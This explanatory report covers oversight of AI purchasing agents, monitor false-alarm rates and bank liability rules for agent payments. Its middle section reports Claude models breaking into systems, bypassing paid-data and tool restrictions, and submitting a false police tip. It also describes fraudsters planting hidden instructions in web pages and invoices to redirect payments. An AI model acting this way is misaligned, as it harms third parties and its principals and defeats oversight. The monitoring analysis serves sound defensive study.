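An AI agent can leave a much fuller record than a human buyer. Its provider can store every page it read, every quote it received and every message it sent. The owner could then list every order for which the agent passed over a cheaper offer. She could also measure something like the "unusually close" relationship that colleagues notice in human fraudsters. If the packaging firm's share of her spending on boxes rose from 30 to 80 percent without a price cut, she would have good reason to investigate.

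The record has to include the agent's notes and the evidence it used, such as the reading from the storeroom scales. The agent should not be able to change the record, since human fraudsters altered electronic files in 28 percent of ACFE's cases. If the provider earns commission on the boxes, the owner needs her own copy, because the provider has little reason to look for that problem.

Other ways of detecting abuse by a person do not work with an agent. No colleague overhears its telephone calls, and it does not make suspicious luxury purchases. If the bakery's money is going to a fraudster who planted instructions for the agent on a website, the owner will never see the fraudster spend it.

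Suppliers and customers can still give tips, and nearly a third of the tips in the fraud study came from them. The mill's driver may see that the storeroom is already full. But if he emails the bakery about it, the agent may read the message instead of the owner. The owner should give her suppliers her own telephone number and tell them what she wants to hear about. She could also name her business partner as a trusted contact, whom the payment company would call if the agent's spending suddenly changed.

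She can also switch the agent off for one week every few months, while she or an employee does the ordering by hand, starting with a check of the shelves. That would reveal any flour the agent had miscounted, and perhaps a monthly payment for something nobody remembers ordering.

### Nine bad payments among 109 alerts

Software can check every record, but because bad payments are rare, most of its alerts can be false alarms. Suppose a payment company handles 10,000 payments by AI agents, of which 10 are bad. Its monitor catches 90 percent of bad payments and wrongly flags 1 percent of good ones. It therefore catches 9 of the 10 bad payments but also flags about 100 of the 9,990 good ones. Only 9 of the roughly 109 alerts, or about one in twelve, concern a bad payment.

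Better detection does not help much with this, whereas fewer false alarms do:

| Bad payments caught | Good payments flagged | Total alerts | Share of alerts that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (9) | 1% (100) | 109 | 8% |
| 99% (about 10) | 1% (100) | 110 | 9% |
| 90% (9) | 0.1% (10) | 19 | 47% |
| 70% (7) | 0.1% (10) | 17 | 41% |

If each alert takes five minutes to check, 109 alerts take about nine hours. A reviewer who has just cleared 30 ordinary flour orders in a row may not look hard at the next one. If she wrongly clears a third of the bad payments the monitor has flagged, she stops only 6 of the 10. The monitor in the last row might therefore do better in practice than the one in the first row, although it flags fewer bad payments.

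Checking a random sample is a poor way for the company to find out how many bad payments the monitor misses. One bad payment remains among the 9,891 that the monitor did not flag, and a sample of 200 would include it only about 2 percent of the time. The company could instead plant 20 false invoices and count how many the monitor flags. If it flags 18, it probably catches most bad invoices of that type. The test cannot cover types of abuse that nobody has thought of.

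This is mainly a problem for banks and payment companies. A bakery that places 25 orders a month, or 300 a year, would get about three false alarms a year from the same monitor, and the owner could easily check each one. At the same rate of one bad payment in 1,000, the bakery would have a bad payment about every three years, and the main risk is that the owner will have stopped expecting one by then.

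AI companies have the opposite problem of too many records to review by hand. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how, after Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, the company searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, still far too many for people to read, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about, or one for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts, and no others as serious.

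An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had found only three of the four. The fourth, from January 2026, was found only in August, because it was in a set of transcripts that the company had not realised it needed to search. A complete record therefore did not guarantee detection.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed a different group of incidents, which better showed how an agent's unwanted act can go unnoticed. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models that ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got round restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a web-fetching tool. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. They occurred in tests and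 internal use, so they do not show how often customers' agents do such things.

In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and filled in the police tip form. It wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Its instructions banned making purchases, logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data and doing anything destructive, but not submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

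The police did not know about the false tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, more than eleven weeks later, the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026). They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

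Both sides had a record of the tip from the first day. The spam filter kept it from wasting a detective's time, but as a result no detective called to ask who had sent it. No money moved, so no odd entry appeared on a statement either.

A principal would find the cases involving paid data even harder to detect. If the bakery's agent bypassed the charge for a report on flour prices, the publisher would lose the money and the owner would get the report for free. She would have no loss to investigate and might be pleased with the agent.

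The gap in the tip-form instructions also matters for purchases. An agent told not to "make purchases" could still submit the mill's form for an order on 30 days' credit, treating it as just another form. A monitor that checked only payments would miss the order for a month. The owner's daily summary should therefore list every form the agent has submitted and every message it has sent to a supplier, along with the payments.

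## Who bears the loss when an AI agent gets it wrong

Whether a principal gets her money back after a bad payment depends on what went wrong and how the agent paid. The main question in payment law is whether she authorised the payment, and it matters much less whether the purchase made sense.

### Four failures and a spoiled holiday

Suppose a woman gives an AI agent the login to her bank account and tells it to pay household bills of up to 200 dollars each. She could lose money in four ways:

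- Stolen credential: a hacker takes her login from the AI company's computers and sends himself 2,000 dollars.
- Broken limit: the agent pays a plumber's bill of 900 dollars.
- Misread instruction: she asks the agent to renew her car insurance, and it renews the policy on a car she has sold.
- Deceived agent: a fraudster emails a false electricity bill for 180 dollars, and the agent pays it.

Wagman describes a larger case of a misread instruction, in which an agent books a 5,000-dollar holiday for the wrong weekend and at a distant hotel. Wagman writes that existing dispute procedures may sometimes help the traveller, but that they do not clearly establish who should bear a loss that comes from the agent's judgement.

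### American consumers' bank accounts

Regulation E limits a customer's losses from unauthorised transfers. A customer whose card or login is stolen loses at most 50 dollars if she tells the bank within two business days of learning of the theft, and usually at most 500 if she takes longer. She can lose more if an unauthorised transfer appears on her statement and she doesn't report it within 60 days. If she disputes a transfer, the bank has to prove that she authorised it.

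These caps do not apply when the customer gave someone the means of access. If a father lends his daughter his debit card to withdraw $100 and she takes $600, he cannot make the bank refund the $600. He is liable for all her withdrawals until he tells the bank that she no longer has his permission. The Korean news report *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026) points out that the official commentary illustrates this rule with family members and co-workers and does not mention AI agents.

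It probably would not help a customer to argue that an AI agent is not a person and that she therefore never gave her login to "a person". A transfer is unauthorised only if a person other than the customer started it without actual authority and she received no benefit from it. If the software is her tool, she made the 900-dollar payment herself. If the AI company counts as the person she gave her login to, the exclusion for transfers started by such a person applies. She also benefited from the payment, since the plumber had done the work.

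A hacker's transfer is unauthorised because the customer never gave him access, so the bank must refund any loss above the cap. The commentary also treats a transfer as unauthorised if the person making it got the login from the customer by fraud. The same should therefore apply if a fraudster tricks her agent into revealing the login and then empties the account. If he instead persuades the agent to send him the money, she probably bears the loss, because she gave the agent access. Who bears the loss therefore depends on how the fraudster got the money, which she may never be able to establish.

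Telling the bank to stop the agent may not be enough. If the agent logs in with the customer's password, the bank may be unable to tell its logins from hers, so she should also change the password.

### Credit cards

Regulation Z, the federal rule on consumer credit, caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at 50 dollars. Use is unauthorised if the person using the card has no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder receives no benefit. Since apparent authority is enough to make a use authorised, a limit known only to the cardholder and her delegate gives her little protection here too.

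A US appeals court applied this test in *Towers World Airways v PHH Aviation Systems* (1991). A company had given a pilot its fuel card for some flights but not charters, and he used it to buy about $89,000 of fuel for charters. The court held the company liable because giving him the card had led fuel sellers to believe he could use it. A cardholder who types her card number into an AI agent's settings does something similar. She would have a better defence if the merchant had received a signed mandate showing the limit on the agent's authority.

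The $50 cap also covers cards for business use, so it would protect a bakery if a hacker stole its card number. But a company that gets ten or more cards for its employees from one issuer may agree to accept more liability.

Consumers who pay by credit card can also dispute a charge for goods that the seller did not deliver as agreed. If an agent buys boots from a fake shop and nothing arrives, the cardholder can dispute the charge even though her agent had authority to buy them. Regulation E contains no equivalent for debit cards, although the card networks' own rules often provide one. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that the two kinds of card give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase.

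Neither right helps Wagman's traveller much. OpenAI's terms for its wallet preserve the usual card disputes and leave returns to the merchant, but the hotel has provided the room that the agent booked. She may have a better complaint about the checked bags if the airline's agent concealed the change, although it misled her software and she never saw the offer. Her best remedy may be to cancel quickly, since airlines selling tickets in the United States must generally let passengers cancel within 24 hours if they booked at least a week before departure. A booking confirmation sent to her phone could therefore save more of the 5,000 dollars than a legal claim would.

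### Transfers from a business account

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code governs most bank transfers by American businesses. The first question under Article 4A is whether the customer authorised the payment order, which is decided by the ordinary law of agency. A customer who did not authorise the order may still bear the loss if she and the bank had agreed a security procedure, such as a password and a code. The bank must show that the procedure was a commercially reasonable protection against unauthorised orders, and that the bank followed it and acted in good faith.

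The business can still recover its money if it proves that the thief got in through neither someone it had entrusted with its payments nor a source it controlled. It is unclear how this rule would apply if a hacker took the login from the AI company. The bakery does not control that company's computers, but the bank could argue that the bakery had entrusted the company with its payments.

Suppose a fraudster emails the bakery's agent a false invoice from the mill for 2,370 dollars, with a new account number. The agent signs in correctly and sends the money. Because the order passes the security procedure, the bakery will probably bear the loss. Citibank's *Agreement for Online Funds Transfers* (2026) states that its procedure "is not intended to detect errors in the contents of my instruction".

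An owner can also weaken her position by making the agent's job easier. For example, she may be tempted to turn off a fingerprint check because it would stop the agent from paying suppliers at night. If she refuses a reasonable security procedure offered by the bank, chooses a weaker one, and agrees in writing to accept orders that pass the weaker one, Article 4A treats that procedure as reasonable. Under Citibank's agreement, customers who do not use its mobile app acknowledge that they are declining an additional security procedure.

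A customer can better protect herself by giving the bank a written instruction that restricts which payments it may accept, for example none to a new account. A bank that ignores the instruction cannot rely on the security procedure if it received the instruction in time and the instruction does not conflict with their agreement.

### Consent and scams in the UK and the EU

British banks must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer bears at most £35 of the loss from a stolen login unless she acted fraudulently or was grossly negligent with the login. A bank might argue that giving the login to outside software against the bank's advice is grossly negligent, but there is no general rule to that effect.

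The Payment Services Regulations 2017 allow a customer to consent to payments in advance instead of approving each one. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from the British defence and security institute RUSI, describes a very small business whose agent settles invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text instructing the agent to use new bank details, and the agent does so. The bank can argue that the owner consented when she set the agent up. She can reply that she agreed to pay her suppliers at their known accounts, a much narrower permission than letting the agent choose who gets the money. The rules do not make clear which permission a customer gives.

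Since October 2024, banks in Britain have also had to refund up to £85,000 per claim to consumers, charities and very small businesses that fraudsters trick into sending money. The paying and receiving banks share the cost equally. The scheme covers only transfers within the UK, so it would not have helped Fiona Philipp, whose money went abroad.

The definition requires the fraudster to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer", and RUSI notes that it does not explain what happens if he deceives only the consumer's software. The owner may then fall outside both routes, one because the payment looks authorised and the other because no person was deceived. She has a fairly good answer to this. If the agent is her tool and its payment counts as hers, then deceiving the agent should count as deceiving her. A bank could hardly treat the agent's decision as the owner's when deciding whether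 she consented, and as somebody else's when deciding whether she was scammed.

The European Union's current payments directive, from 2015, also requires refunds of unauthorised payments and allows advance consent, but it gives scam victims no general right to a refund. In November 2025, the Council and the European Parliament provisionally agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation that will partly change this. The regulation will apply only after formal adoption and a transition period, so a payment made in December 2026 still comes under the directive.

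Under the deal, a bank will have to refund a customer defrauded by someone posing as the bank, if the customer promptly reports the fraud to the police and the bank. The refund rule would not cover a fraudster posing as the mill. The deal also treats a payment as unauthorised if a fraudster starts or alters it. A court might have to decide whether hidden text that changes the account number in an agent's payment "alters" the payment or merely leads the agent to make a different one.

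### The same failure under different rules

The table shows who would probably bear most of the loss, assuming the customer reports it in time and the bank did not know about her private limit.

| Failure | US consumer bank account | US credit card | US business transfer | UK consumer account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credential | Bank | Card issuer | Often the business, if the bank followed a reasonable procedure | Bank |
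| Broken limit | Customer | Probably the customer | Probably the business | Unsettled |
| Misread instruction | Customer | Customer | Business | Customer |
| Deceived agent | Probably the customer | Seller or its bank, if a consumer's goods never arrive | Business | Unsettled |

### What American banks did in October and November 2026

Before courts had settled these questions, JPMorgan Chase, Citi, Bank of America and the brokerage firm Charles Schwab all said in the same week in October that outside AI agents could not move their customers' money, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Schwab was blocking Meta's Muse agent dozens of times a week. The banks still let approved services read balances.

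JPMorgan and Bank of America cited security and liability as reasons for restricting AI agents' access to accounts. JPMorgan warned of thousands of "rogue agents" and said it would keep outside agents out until it had built its own tools to protect customers. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Bank of America said it would keep its restriction while it worked out who was liable for payments that AI authorised, and that a human should approve money leaving an account.

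The banks also have money at stake. The average American checking account pays 0.1 percent interest, and an agent could easily move idle cash to one paying 3 percent or more. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold 1.6 trillion dollars in deposits that pay no interest. Albu cites an estimate by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo that paying 3 percent on those deposits would cost the three banks 47 billion dollars a year, close to half their combined earnings. That is a reason to look carefully at a rule that keeps out only other companies' agents, though the security concerns may still be valid.

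A ban cannot stop every agent that has a customer's password. Banks had already found AI agents active inside customers' accounts, CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts, and banks aren't happy* (2026) reported in October. In November several banks turned to their contracts:

- PNC changed its terms on 18 November, and disclaims responsibility for an outside agent to which a customer has given access.
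- Citizens emailed customers that week, warning them that they were responsible for everything an AI assistant did.
- Citi added a clause that makes customers responsible even if the agent misunderstands them, exceeds its permission or leaks their login to someone else.
- Wells Fargo's new terms took effect on 24 November. According to 송, they treat an AI agent as the customer's representative and its transactions as authorised, including ones the customer did not want.

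Under its transfer agreement, Citi will treat an agent's instructions as authorised "even if they exceed or otherwise conflict with any prompts", and it accepts no duty to investigate whether the agent had permission. A Citi spokesperson said the bank wanted customers to understand the risk of sharing their credentials. Customers don't have to sign anything to accept such changes. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) says the new terms apply to customers who keep using its online services.

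A standard clause that predates AI agents covers services that use a customer's password to download her account data. The clause, which the contract database Law Insider reproduces from several banking agreements, makes the service her agent and holds her responsible for its transactions, and even for those of "unauthorized persons".

### Whether a contract can override the law

The new terms change little when an agent exceeds a limit or misreads an instruction. Under Regulation E, a customer who has given an agent access already bears those losses until she tells the bank to stop accepting the agent's transactions.

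The clause about leaked logins goes much further. If a hacker takes the login from the AI company and empties the account, the theft counts under Citi's terms as the customer's own authorised act. But the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the statute behind Regulation E, forbids any agreement that waives a consumer's rights under it. A bank cannot raise the 50-dollar cap by contract, and it should not be able to avoid the cap by redefining a theft as an authorised payment, so the clause is probably unenforceable against a consumer in that case. For the same reason, a bank could not hold a consumer to transfers the agent made after she had told the bank to stop them.

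Citi's transfer agreement makes customers responsible for requests made in their name, authorised or not, but only "to the fullest extent permitted by law". According to 송, its clause on AI agents has a similar exception. A customer who reads that she is liable for a hack may not realise that the exception could cover her whole loss.

Contracts cannot raise the 50-dollar cap on a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use, except for companies with ten or more cards. For business transfers, Article 4A lets the bank accept more of the loss by written agreement but does not let the parties otherwise change the rules on security procedures. A bank whose contract declares every agent's payment authorised must therefore still show that its security procedure was reasonable. A court decides whether it was, even if the contract calls the procedure reasonable, as Citi's does.

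송 reports that no court or regulator appeared to have tested the new terms when they came out. Until one does, the terms may work mainly by discouraging complaints, since few people will sue a bank over 600 dollars after reading that they agreed to bear the loss. Regulators had privately welcomed the October restrictions on access, according to Albu, but they may be less happy with the contracts. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) said on 7 December that regulators were reportedly examining whether the banks' liability policies were unfair.

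### Who should pay instead

The banks' terms would make the customer bear the loss. The argument for this is that she chose the agent, wrote its instructions and benefits from its work, and she can limit her losses by giving it a small account of its own. That is reasonable when the loss comes from a badly worded request, but weak when it comes from a leak at the AI company, whose security she cannot inspect. If most large banks adopt the same terms, she cannot easily avoid them by changing banks.

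Making banks pay for agents' mistakes would give them a reason to delay odd transfers and question new payees, as Britain's reimbursement scheme does. But a bank sees only the payment, so it cannot know that an agent booked a traveller's trip for the wrong weekend. If banks had to cover the loss from every misunderstanding, they would probably block outside agents or charge all their customers for the mistakes of a few agents.

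Merchants can sometimes take back a mistaken purchase and lose little money. A mill can resell 28 unopened sacks of flour for nearly their full price, whereas the bakery that ordered them might have to throw them away. But a general right to return an agent's purchases would invite abuse, because any customer who changed her mind could blame the software. It would also hurt merchants who can't recover the sale, such as a hotel that has already turned other guests away to hold her room. The case for making the merchant bear the loss is much stronger when its own agent got the customer to accept worse terms by hiding something.

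A New York enforcement attorney argued at a banking conference in November that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, PYMNTS reports. A provider can see the same mistake across thousands of users and correct it for all of them. It can also spread the cost across its users. If one user in 100 loses $1,200 a year this way, full compensation costs $12 per user a year, which a $20 monthly subscription could cover.

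The best objection to provider liability is that the loss rate would not stay at one in 100 if users could claim for any disappointing purchase. An agent that pays 900 dollars under a 200-dollar limit has plainly exceeded its instructions, but it is unclear whether a place 40 minutes away breaks an instruction to book "somewhere near the beach". Provider liability therefore suits broken limits better than poor judgement, unless the provider has to check with the user before buying anything nonrefundable.

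Wagman cites product liability as a precedent for dividing losses along a supply chain. But product liability law usually compensates people for injuries and damaged property, and a wrongly booked flight causes neither. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly covers software but also excludes purely financial losses. A legislature would have to extend the law before the traveller could use it.

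Wagman also suggests making whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply bear the loss. The card industry did something like this when it introduced chips. If a counterfeit card was used and one party had not adopted chips, that party bore certain losses, which gave shops and banks a strong incentive to upgrade. For AI agents, a wallet provider that accepted a payment without checking the mandate's limit could bear any amount over the limit.

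Her example shows why this is harder to apply to judgement. The provider could have prevented the wrong weekend by checking the dates against the traveller's calendar. The traveller could have prevented the distant hotel by stating a maximum distance. The airline could have shown clearly that its counteroffer left out the bags. A different party could therefore have prevented each failure most cheaply, and an inquiry into a 70-dollar baggage fee would cost more than the fee. Fixed rules for each type of failure would be cheaper to run but would sometimes make the wrong party pay.

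Clear rules would at least let companies price and insure the risk. Wagman doubts that the companies now writing technical standards will write such rules, because each would prefer that someone else bear the loss. Bank of America is writing liability rules with agent developers, according to PYMNTS. Such rules could settle what a bank and a developer owe each other but still leave the customer with the loss if nobody involved in writing them represents the customer.
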